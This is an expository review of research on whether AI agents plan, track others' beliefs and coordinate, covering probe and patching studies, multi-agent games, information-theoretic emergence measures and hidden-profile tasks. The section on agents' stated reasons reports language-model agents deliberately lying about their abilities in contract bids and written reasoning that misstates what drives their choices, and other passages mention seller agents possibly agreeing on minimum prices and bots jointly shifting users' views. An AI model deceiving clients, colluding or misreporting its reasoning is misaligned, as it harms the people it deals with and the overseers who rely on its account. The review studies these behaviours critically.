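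Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid. It updates all three layers three times before each move, and the researchers call each update a tick.

They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers could label the squares only after each game. A probe given just the 32 activations for one square did far better than one given the board. With five possible answers, such a probe has only 32 × 5 = 160 weights,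 too few to work out a Sokoban solution on its own.

When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious but impossible route, then switched to a longer one that worked.

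These were selected examples, so the researchers also measured the effect across 1,000 games. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each game, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. During those ticks, the probes became better at predicting the agent's later moves. The board did not change, so the improvement must have come from the network's computation.

The researchers then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. On squares along the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations (new g = g + wₖ). At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led into it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

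| Plan edited | Layer | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success varied widely between sets of random weights, so the first-layer result for boxes is weak evidence by itself. The third-layer result is much stronger.

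This is better evidence of planning than good play is, because an agent with a plan and an agent with good rules of thumb would both take the short route. The researchers kept the board the same and changed only the network's representation of future moves. The agent then took a worse route but still solved the puzzle, whereas general damage would more likely have made it fail. This experiment would not be possible on Block's lookup machine, because it would have no such plan to edit.

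*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports similar ablation results in a separately trained network of the same design. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one activation per square. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the planned paths of the agent and the boxes. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 channels chosen at random from the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

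Taufeeque and colleagues also found the weights that extend a path from one square to the next. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4. The researchers found the same kind of organisation in four more networks from separate training runs. Agents trained separately can therefore develop similar internal methods if they share a design and a task.

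Nothing in Sokoban moves unless the player moves it. An agent can plan well there without representing what anyone else wants.

### Where the partners are going

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked for representations of other agents' intentions in a game where three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent could see where everything was, but not which landmark the others were heading for. At each of the 25 time steps, a linear probe used one agent's activations to predict which landmark another agent would end up on.

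With ordinary training, the agents divided up the landmarks by habit. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the successful games, so a probe could have predicted its goal by always giving the same answer. The researchers therefore trained new agents and shuffled their order in every game, which prevented these habits. Probes of the new agents' first hidden layer predicted their partners' destinations correctly 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They also did better than probes of the raw observations, so the network had made this information easier to read.

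Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model one another's intentions, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They never edited the activations, so they could not tell whether the agents used the information the probes decoded. Researchers could test this by editing the first layer's activations to represent a partner heading for landmark 2 and seeing whether the agent then avoids that landmark. The probes also did better than chance at the first time step, when the agent could see its partners' positions but not how they were moving. The probes may therefore have been partly decoding a comparison of distances, such as which partner is nearest to which landmark.

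The researchers also paired agents with scripted partners that always went to the same landmarks. Agents with ordinary training did badly when their usual landmark was taken. Agent 3's group covered all three landmarks in 78 per cent of games when landmark 3 was free, but in 5 per cent or less when either of the others was free. Agents from the shuffled training did about as well with scripted partners as with trained ones. Shuffling also removed the agents' fixed habits, which alone could explain the improvement, so the result does not show that their representations of their partners' goals helped.

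### How language models track what characters know

The internal evidence is more detailed for language models that answer questions about characters in a story. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories similar to false-belief tests. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what Carla believes is in her container (coffee) or what Bob believes is in Carla's (unknown).

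The researchers ran the model on pairs of stories, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, though they also studied a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model.

In one pair of stories, the answer to the first was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The other story used new drinks and reversed the order of the characters, so its answer, "tea", was the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the final position before the answer from the tea story into the coffee story. The model answered "tea" when they copied them after layer 56, but between layers 34 and 52 it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story.

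Beer was the first drink mentioned in the coffee story, though it was the wrong answer to both questions. In these middle layers, the model apparently holds a pointer to the drink, something like "the one mentioned first", and only later retrieves the word from the story. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. A learned association between Carla and coffee would not explain why the answer became "beer".

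A similar mechanism handles what the characters can see. When a story says that Bob cannot observe Carla, and the model is asked what Bob believes is in her container, it answers "unknown". When the researchers copied in activations from a version in which Bob can observe her, the model named the drink. Copying only the activations for the sentence about who can see whom worked between layers 10 and 23, and copying only those at the question and answer positions worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, they had to copy both, which suggests that the model looks up the sentence in those middle layers.

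This is causal evidence that a model can track who knows what, and that its answers depend on this tracking. It weakens the claim that models only match familiar stories. But the stories were explicit about who could see whom, and the model was instructed to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. The same look-up could also help answer a question about which drawer holds a key, and the researchers consider it a general mechanism for reasoning about a text, so it may not be specific to reasoning about minds. The model was also answering questions about characters, not choosing its own move against a partner.

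### Language models in the middle of a game

Two studies from 2026 examined language models while they played games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games with two possible actions against fixed opponents. They also played a simplified poker game and The Chameleon against other language-model agents. In The Chameleon, all the players but one know a secret word and try to find out who doesn't.

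Researchers trained linear probes to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a model's activations just before each move. They also asked the model for these facts directly, and the probes were more accurate than its answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, which required a different method of reading the activations. Equally simple probes trained on the raw game information came close to the activation probes' accuracy only when predicting how often a fixed opponent chose each action, which can be estimated by counting. They did little better than chance at predicting an opponent's type, so the models had computed something that was not easy to read from the prompt.

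The models made poor use of the information that probes read from their activations. Sobotka and colleagues report that choosing the best action given that information would have improved the payoff in about 95 per cent of games. Editing the activations towards a particular belief changed the models' actions only weakly. Putting the probe readings in the prompt affected their actions more, but did not consistently improve their results. The gap between information and action resembles the one in rock, paper, scissors, but here the unused information was inside the model and often more accurate than the model's own answers.

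These probes were trained on the true answers, so they extract the most accurate information a linear method can find. A model may be unable to read its own activations as accurately. Sobotka and colleagues call this information the model's "internal beliefs", but they say the term need not match what philosophers mean by belief.

Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, report a closer link between belief and action in a small model that reasons in writing before it acts. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of program:

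- one that always cooperates
- one that always defects
- one that chooses at random
- tit-for-tat
- one that cooperates until the model defects, then defects forever

The researchers did not tell the model which opponent it was facing. After each sentence of its reasoning, they asked it to identify the opponent and choose its next move, and recorded the probability of each answer.

In 250 games, against each of the five opponents, changes in the model's view of its opponent predicted later changes in its choice better than the reverse. Against the program that always defects, the model's view typically settled 29 per cent of the way through its reasoning, and its choice 98 per cent of the way through. This order is consistent with a belief guiding an action but doesn't prove it, because a model that usually writes about its opponent before its decision would show the same order even if something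 else determined both.

The model could also play well without identifying its opponent. It recognised the random program only 26 per cent of the time, yet gave the best move against it an average probability of 0.87, because defecting is the best reply to a random opponent and the model tended to defect when unsure. This habit hurt the model against tit-for-tat. As both players defected more, the last ten rounds, which were all the model could see, looked more and more like play against a program that always defects.

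All these opponents were fixed programs of well-known types. *TriEx* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining the reasoning of language-model agents, says it remains unclear whether such agents develop internal structures for modelling others. Neither Das and Dube nor Sobotka and colleagues compared a model's activations with familiar partners to its activations with unfamiliar ones. There is very little direct evidence about what happens inside agents from different developers when they interact.

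### What agents write about their reasons

Most researchers cannot see inside commercial models, so they often rely on what the models write. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a strong claim from such text in *Evolving Deception*. In their simulations, two agents competed for a contract. For example, a junior developer who needs 21 days might bid for a job due in 14 days. Each agent's prompt included its true costs and abilities, but the client saw only what the agents said. After a session, an agent wrote a reflection on why it had won or lost, then rewrote its own instructions. GPT-4o played the client and, in a separate role, compared each agent's statements with the truth.

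False claims were common even when the instructions said nothing about deception. To find out whether the claims were deliberate, Ying and colleagues sorted the agents' reflections by stated intent. With no guidance towards honesty or deception during the reflection, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose deception in 80 per cent of turns and a Qwen model in 60 per cent. The researchers conclude that the agents lied on purpose.

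Part of this inference is sound, because the true figures were in the prompt, as they were in Emergence World. The reflections add less than the paper suggests. Ying and colleagues call them "internal states", but they are text, and the researchers did not examine activations. This part of the study used three models and ten scenarios. Its instructions explicitly allowed the agents to misrepresent themselves, so an agent that wrote about choosing deception may have been repeating that permission.

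Some of the study's figures also suggest a gap between what agents wrote and what they did. When the researchers guided agents towards honesty, the model Kimi K2 wrote in 60 per cent of turns that it would stop deceiving. Its false claims appeared in fewer turns, but their total rose from about 3.7 per session without guidance to more than five with it. Ying and colleagues interpret the rise as more intense rhetoric, although they define this measure as the number of distinct deceptive claims.

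They also asked agents to identify their own deceptions. Without guidance towards deception, Gemini and Qwen recognised all of them, but with it Gemini recognised only 67 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent. The researchers call this self-deception. However, the guidance had told agents that deceptive tactics were authorised, so the agents may have stopped calling those tactics deception. Probes could help decide between these explanations. If the activations distinguished false claims from true ones as clearly as they did without the guidance, the agents would have changed only what they called deception.

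Other evidence shows that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what causes its choices. Das and Dube cite work by Lanham and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, who found that models often settle on an answer early in their reasoning and that the rest of the text has little effect. In Das and Dube's own games, the written reasoning did affect the choice, but it was incomplete. In one round against tit-for-tat, the idea of exploiting the opponent could be read from the activations 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote "exploit". The models that Sobotka and colleagues studied answered questions about their opponents less accurately than their activations would have allowed.

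An agent's text is still useful. A reflection that goes into an agent's next instructions can change what it does, just as editing the GPT-4 sellers' notes changed their prices. The reflection is therefore better evidence about the next bid than about the last one, and researchers can test its effect by editing it and checking whether the bids change.

Researchers can also test intent without relying on text. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intent by how behaviour adapts when an observer changes the environment. Its example is a game in which an agent runs to a coin at the end of a level. If the agent still runs to the end when the coin is somewhere else, it did not intend to get the coin. In the junior developer's case, researchers could extend the deadline from 14 days to 30. An agent that lied to meet the deadline would then have no reason to hide that it needs 21 days. If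 it still claimed to need less, it might have a habit of exaggerating.

### Messages that change nothing

Agents also send one another messages, and here too information can be present without being used. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) describes a signalling game in which a sender sees an object and sends a message, and a receiver has to pick out the object from several. The messages mean nothing at first but gain meaning as training rewards both agents for correct choices. Success in this game shows that the message worked, because the receiver has no other information about which object to pick. In most other settings, agents can also learn about one another in other ways.

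Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two conditions for communication. In positive signalling, an agent's messages are related to what it sees or is about to do. In positive listening, a message changes what the other agent does. The researchers trained pairs of agents on games whose payoffs changed every round. Both agents could see the payoffs and exchange messages before choosing an action.

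The agents appeared to communicate, because their messages gave information about their next action. The researchers measured this as mutual information, which is 0 when messages and actions are unrelated. They then trained other agents, replacing every message with a random one before it arrived.

| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
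| Random messages delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The messages were just as informative about the sender's action when they could not have influenced anyone. Lowe and colleagues traced this to the network layers that produced both an agent's message and its action. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the action to take, so the messages were sorted that way too. When separate networks produced the message and the action, the relationship between them almost disappeared. The receivers had little use for the messages, since they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs.

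To measure listening directly, the researchers changed the message and kept everything else the same. In the game with two actions, this made almost no difference to the receiver's choice in 89 per cent of cases, and it had even less effect in larger games. They advise against cutting off the messages instead, because a network may do badly with any unusual input, even if the messages it normally receives contain nothing useful. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, also notes that a receiver may ignore a message however informative it is.

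Researchers could apply this test to the agreement on minimum prices in Anthropic's pricing experiment, because the agents might have charged the same prices without discussing them. Researchers could replace one agent's proposal with an equally fluent message that names a different minimum and leave the rest of the context unchanged. If the other sellers changed their prices to match, the proposal would have affected what they charged. If they did not, the conversation might have had as little effect as the messages in Lowe and colleagues' games.

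## Whether a group of agents has structure its members lack

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term emergent agency for capabilities or goals that a group has but its members lack. Its example is a termite colony, which can build a mound that no single termite could. If groups of AI agents have such agency, a group might plan something that none of its members plans. Researchers who probe or edit agents usually examine them one at a time, so they could miss a strategy that belongs only to the group.

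### The group as the agent

The paper treats capabilities and goals separately. One program might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules, and a third synthesise chemicals. Connected, they might design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. The paper's example of a group goal is a hypothetical set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises user engagement or filters out unwanted content, but together they gradually change users' political views. Following Dennett, the paper attributes a goal to a system only when doing so helps predict its behaviour. An observer could therefore attribute the goal of changing political views to the bots as a group and not to any single bot.

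*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about what it calls functional agency. A system has functional agency if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first condition. The paper treats all three conditions as matters of degree and argues that a system can have a high degree of functional agency even if its members do not. For example, agents that tell one another how confident they are might catch errors that each would miss alone.

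Their simplest case has two agents, one of which splits up a task and gives part of it to the other. They argue that each agent can choose only how to pursue a goal, but that the pair also sets some of its own goals. This case is not very convincing, because the first agent set the second one's goal, so an observer can explain what happened without treating the pair as an agent.

The general position is harder to dismiss because it applies the same standard to groups and individuals. If treating ten agents as one predicts their behaviour better than ten separate predictions do, someone who accepts Dennett's account of belief has little reason to apply it only to the individual agents.

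Neither paper shows that this has happened. Miehling and colleagues say such emergence is not automatic. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The nearest case it cites is a swarm of simple robots that built large structures without central control. To look for such cases, researchers need a way to measure whether the whole predicts something that the parts do not.

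### Information that only the parts together carry

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Seeing how the coin landed removes all that uncertainty, so it gives 1 bit, while seeing an unrelated coin gives 0 bits.

When two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about an outcome Y, the total can be split into four parts:

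I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources provide about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Each source alone therefore gives the redundant part plus its own unique part.

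Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, but seeing both determines it. Now suppose there are two records of a single coin toss, and the outcome is how that coin landed. Either record is enough to know the outcome, and the other adds nothing.

| Information about the outcome, in bits | Exclusive-or of two coins | Two copies of one coin |
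|---|---|---|
| From the first source alone | 0 | 1 |
| From the second source alone | 0 | 1 |
| From both together | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant part | 0 | 1 |
| Unique parts | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic part | 1 | 0 |

The total is 1 bit in both cases, so it would not by itself distinguish a pair that has to work together from a pair of duplicates.

These examples have only one possible split, but most cases have more than one, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to choose a way to measure one of the parts. A common choice sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources provide separately.

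The choice matters even with two coins. Suppose the outcome is 1 only if both land heads. Together the coins give 0.811 bits about the outcome, and each alone gives 0.311. Under the common choice, the redundant part is 0.311 bits and the synergistic part is 0.5. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) instead measures synergy as the most anyone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either coin, and gets 0.311 bits for the same case.

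### A practical test for larger groups

The number of parts grows so quickly that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) offers a shortcut that researchers can use with larger groups. They choose a signal V that describes the whole group, such as its total error, and calculate

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

where Xₖ is what agent k is doing. The first term measures how well the group signal predicts its own next value. The sum adds up how well each agent predicts that value separately. If Ψ is positive, the group signal contains information about its future that the agents do not provide one by one.

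Redundancy can make the score negative. Suppose ten agents all switch between a high and a low guess every round. The group's current total gives 1 bit about its next total, but so does each agent's guess. The formula subtracts that same bit ten times, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. If the agents' guesses also jointly contained one bit of pure synergy about the next total, the score would still be 2 − 10 = −8, so a negative score does not rule out synergy. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) explains that a positive score is sufficient for emergence, but that subtracting redundancy repeatedly makes the test less general.

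The test also couldn't distinguish collusion from copying if two sellers both posted a price of 14 in every round. Their prices would never vary, so there would be no uncertainty to reduce, and every term would be zero.

### Ten agents and a hidden sum

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to a guessing game that other researchers had developed for people. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents could not exchange messages or see one another's guesses, and they did not know how many others were playing.

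Agents that all behave alike will usually fail. If the target is 253 and all ten guess 25, the total is 250. If they all move to 26, it is 260. They can reach 253 only by guessing differently, for example if seven guess 25 and three guess 26. Groups of people solve this game reliably by taking on different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to start by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
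- The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the personas and told agents, as a secondary approach, to consider what others might guess and adjust to complement them.

To see what the scores would look like without coordination, Riedl compared them with scores from null models made by shuffling the data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removed any lasting roles. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds, which disrupted the way one round led to the next.

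#### Synergy

On the practical test, with the group's error as the signal, only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually scored higher than their shuffled data at the usual 5 per cent threshold, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. The evidence comes from tests that combine the groups, where scores were above the shuffled baseline with all three prompts. It was strongest with the plain prompt.

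Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents by testing how well their current guesses jointly predicted their next ones. This gave a clearer result. About 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt passed the test individually, compared with 44 per cent of those with personas and 18 per cent of those with personas and an instruction to think about others.

These figures come from an analysis that sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. Riedl repeated it with three categories and two different baselines, one that removed steady trends over time and one that removed the pattern simple programs produce when each follows the midpoint rule and ignores the others. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no synergy beyond the baseline.

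| Pairwise synergy across all groups | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | Yes | Yes | Uncertain (p = 0.099) |
| Three categories, steady trends removed | Yes (p = 0.0004) | Yes (p < 0.0001) | No (p = 0.991) |
| Three categories, midpoint pattern removed | No (p = 0.999) | No (p = 0.896) | Yes (p = 0.025) |

The answer reverses between the last two rows. Riedl prefers the midpoint baseline because it removes synergy that agents could produce by following the feedback independently, and he attributes the p-value of 0.991 to sparse data. His argument is reasonable, but a reader who preferred the other baseline would draw the opposite conclusion about which prompt creates synergy.

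#### Stability

The third prompt, which told agents to think about others, had a much clearer effect on stability. Riedl measured what share of the uncertainty about the group's next error could be removed by knowing three agents' current guesses. This share was indistinguishable from zero with the plain and persona prompts but clearly positive with the third (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). More of the groups given this prompt also contained agents with distinct habits, such as consistently guessing higher than the rest.

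Yet three agents together gave no more information about the next error than the most informative pair among them. Riedl concludes that the stability came from agents aligning with the shared feedback, which makes their behaviour robust but redundant. Agents told to consider others may also have made smaller adjustments, which alone could make the group's error easier to predict.

#### Success

The share of groups that found the number did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl then measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds of each game. Neither predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). He also tested whether the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

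He repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per prompt for each.

| Groups that found the number | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Success was higher with personas for every model. It was lower with the added instruction to think about others for three of the four, although some of the differences are small enough to be chance. If these groups worked because their members represented the other agents, the instruction should have helped more.

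Qwen3's written reasoning suggests why it might not help. Some agents noticed that 8 had been "too low" and 9 "too high", and kept rereading the instructions because no whole number lies between 8 and 9. They did not consider that the other agents had changed their guesses. Some agents did consider this, but they had no way to find out what the rest had guessed, so they reasoned in circles. Riedl had to add a line telling Qwen3 to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

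### What synergy can and cannot establish

Synergy does not show that a group thinks. An exclusive-or gate, a simple electronic component with two inputs, has a full bit of it. Riedl writes of his own results that synergy should not be taken to imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness. He notes that such structure also arises among simple learning agents and in models of how things spread from person to person.

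The results support this worry, since the groups with the plain prompt showed synergy in most of the analyses but little stable coordination. The game links the agents because each guess affects the total, and feedback on the total affects every agent's next guess. The two Amazon booksellers' pricing rules formed a similar loop, which required no thought.

All the agents in a group also ran on the same model. Riedl and Rosas point out that exact clones could produce only redundancy, since they would always do the same thing. Riedl's agents could differ even with identical prompts because the software chose their words partly at random, and each agent then saw its own past guesses. Synergy can therefore arise between copies of one model, so it is not evidence that agents were trained independently. Riedl reports no groups that mixed models from different developers. Such groups might divide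 the work more easily because their members already have different habits, or less easily because they interpret the feedback differently.

The result also depends on what researchers count as a part, which group signal they follow, how far ahead they predict and how they measure redundancy. Riedl treated the agents' guesses as the parts, so his measures cannot show whether an agent's reasoning about its partners influenced those guesses. His tests also covered only pairs and triplets of agents or one overall signal, because a complete decomposition for ten agents would be impractical.

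### The defence of the method

Riedl and Rosas accept much of this. Rosas is the first author of *Reconciling emergences* and Riedl ran the guessing game, so both are defending methods they helped to develop. They argue that researchers already claim AI systems are "more than the sum of their parts", usually without saying what evidence would disprove those claims. Under their rule, which does not make synergy a sign of thought, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task.

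They reply to the objection that simpler measures would be enough by arguing that these often mix up different things. The coin examples support this, since total mutual information is the same for exclusive-or and for two copies. They do not insist that everyone calculate the full decomposition, and see its main value as specifying what a simpler test has captured.

They agree that the theory does not determine the parts, the signal or the measure. Researchers should justify each choice and repeat the analysis with alternatives, including a second measure of redundancy that could disagree with the first. This is good advice, but it doesn't cover what to conclude when the alternatives disagree, as they did in Riedl's analysis with three categories.

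Another objection is that language models' internal components, groups of agents, and pairs of people and AI systems have little in common beyond the word "synergy". Riedl and Rosas answer that very different systems may still combine information in similar ways, and that their predictions across these systems will show whether the comparison is useful.

Riedl and Rosas's most important concession is that synergy describes behaviour, and complicated joint behaviour does not require a complicated joint mechanism. Identifying a mechanism requires intervening on the system. In one study they describe, disabling the components of language models that carried the most synergy harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant components did.

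Riedl intervened by assigning the prompts at random, so his experiment shows that the third prompt made groups more stable. It does not show that complementary roles made them succeed. To test whether they did, researchers could replace one of the ten agents midway through a game with an agent from another group. If the others had come to depend on the original agent's habit of guessing high, the group's error should grow until they adjusted. If the group were only following the shared feedback, a replacement with a similar current guess should make little difference.

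### Groups that fail to pool what they know

In what psychologists call hidden-profile tasks, the members of a group have enough information between them to make the right choice, but only if they combine it. The members all know some of the same facts, and these point to the wrong choice. Each also holds a private fact, and the private facts together point to the right one.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing where to send people during an emergency. They can send them over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire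 is blocking the truck. The two facts about the river rule out the bridge only when combined, and the facts about the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel in the same way. The right answer is North Hill, although the facts known to all four agents make it look like the worst option.

This is close to synergy in the technical sense, because the agents jointly have information that none of them has alone. The important question is whether the group uses that information.

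Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed two options in settings such as hiring or buying property and then voted. In 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option by majority about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

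The lower scores are about what random voting would produce. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would choose the better option 5 times in 16, or 31 per cent. So after discussion, most of these groups did little better than guessing, or did worse, even though their members together had all the facts.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 65 tasks and 15 models from other developers. Groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. On three of the tasks, groups of people also did poorly, with 38.5 per cent right after discussion and 60.4 per cent when everyone had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents got 23.3 and 73.3 per cent right, so having to pool what they knew reduced their accuracy more than it did people's.

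Larger groups tended to do worse. Discussion improved accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Adding one agent instructed to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

The two studies differ on whether better models solve the problem. Anthropic reports that scores rose with model intelligence, while Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Anthropic compared only its own models, and its best result came from a much newer model than any Li and colleagues tested.

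To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could use the facts once they had them, but had not brought them into the discussion. Li and colleagues conclude that agents do not consider what others might know and have not yet said. A simpler explanation is that each agent continued a discussion already heading towards agreement. GPT-4.1's accuracy also rose, to 80 per cent, when agents had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

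Once every agent has posted all its facts, each has the full set in its context and could choose correctly alone. The information that was synergistic has become redundant, so the group succeeds because its members now share the same information, not because it has structure they lack.

Stronger evidence for group-level structure would come from a group that succeeded even though each member knew only some of the facts. In the emergency example, the two agents who know about the river could work out that the bridge will flood and report only that conclusion, and the other two could do the same for the tunnel. The group would then choose North Hill although no agent knew all the reasons. Researchers could check this by limiting what each agent may pass on and questioning the agents separately after the vote. They could then change one private fact, such as whether the dam will release water,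 and see whether the group's choice changed accordingly.

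## Hybrid systems of mixed algorithms, living neurons, or people with AI

Language-model agents in a group often share a model and nearly always share much of their training text, but the parts of a hybrid system may have almost nothing in common. One part might be a textbook algorithm, a layer of mouse neurons or a person. Nobody trained these parts together, and they did not evolve to work together, so neither training nor evolution directly explains their joint behaviour. Some of that behaviour still has a very simple cause.

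### Numbers that sort themselves

A sorting algorithm puts a list of numbers in order. Normally, one program sees the whole list and moves the numbers around. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, instead gave each number its own rule and let it move itself. They intended this as a minimal model of how cells arrange organs in the right order along an embryo's body. They adapted three textbook algorithms:

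- Bubble: an element swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- Insertion: an element waits until everything to its left is in order, then swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller.
- Selection: an element compares itself with whatever occupies the leftmost position and swaps with it if it is smaller, however far apart they are. Otherwise, it tries the next position to the right.

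The researchers then assigned the rules at random within one array of 100 numbers. No element could detect which rule another was following, but every mixture sorted the array completely. Unexpectedly, elements with the same rule tended to sit next to each other partway through sorting.

A four-number array shows how this can happen. Suppose 4 and 2 follow the bubble rule (B), 3 and 1 follow the selection rule (S), and 1 moves first.

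| Step | Array | Neighbouring pairs with the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4B 3S 2B 1S | 0 of 3 |
| 1 swaps with 4 | 1S 3S 2B 4B | 2 of 3 |
| 2 swaps with 3 | 1S 2B 3S 4B | 0 of 3 |

The selection element jumps straight to the front, which leaves the slower bubble elements together at the back. The clusters break up when the slower elements reach their places.

In the full-size arrays, about half of neighbouring pairs matched both at the start and at the end. Zhang and colleagues also labelled elements as two types but gave them all the same rule, to find out how much clustering would occur by chance.

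| Mixture | Peak share of matching neighbours | Peak when both types had the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The control peaks are the right comparison because the share of matching pairs fluctuates as elements move, and a peak is its highest value. By this comparison, the effect is real but modest, between 0.04 and 0.12.

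Zhang and colleagues suspected that differences in speed caused the clustering. Arrays that used only selection needed about 1,096 swaps, while those that used only bubble or insertion needed about 2,450 to 2,480. They then used arrays containing ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, so that clusters could remain after sorting. Clusters remained when selection was in the mixture but not when bubble was mixed with insertion, which supports the explanation because those two are about equally fast. The small effect for bubble and insertion may come from timing, since insertion elements have to wait their turn even though they make about as many swaps in total. Researchers could test the speed explanation by slowing the selection elements until they take as long as the others.

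### Whether the array has goals

Zhang and colleagues use "goal" in a minimal sense, to mean a state that a system has some ability to reach despite a range of challenges. They tested for this by freezing some elements so that these could not move themselves. In some trials, other elements could not move them either. The self-moving arrays ended with fewer errors than the traditional algorithms.

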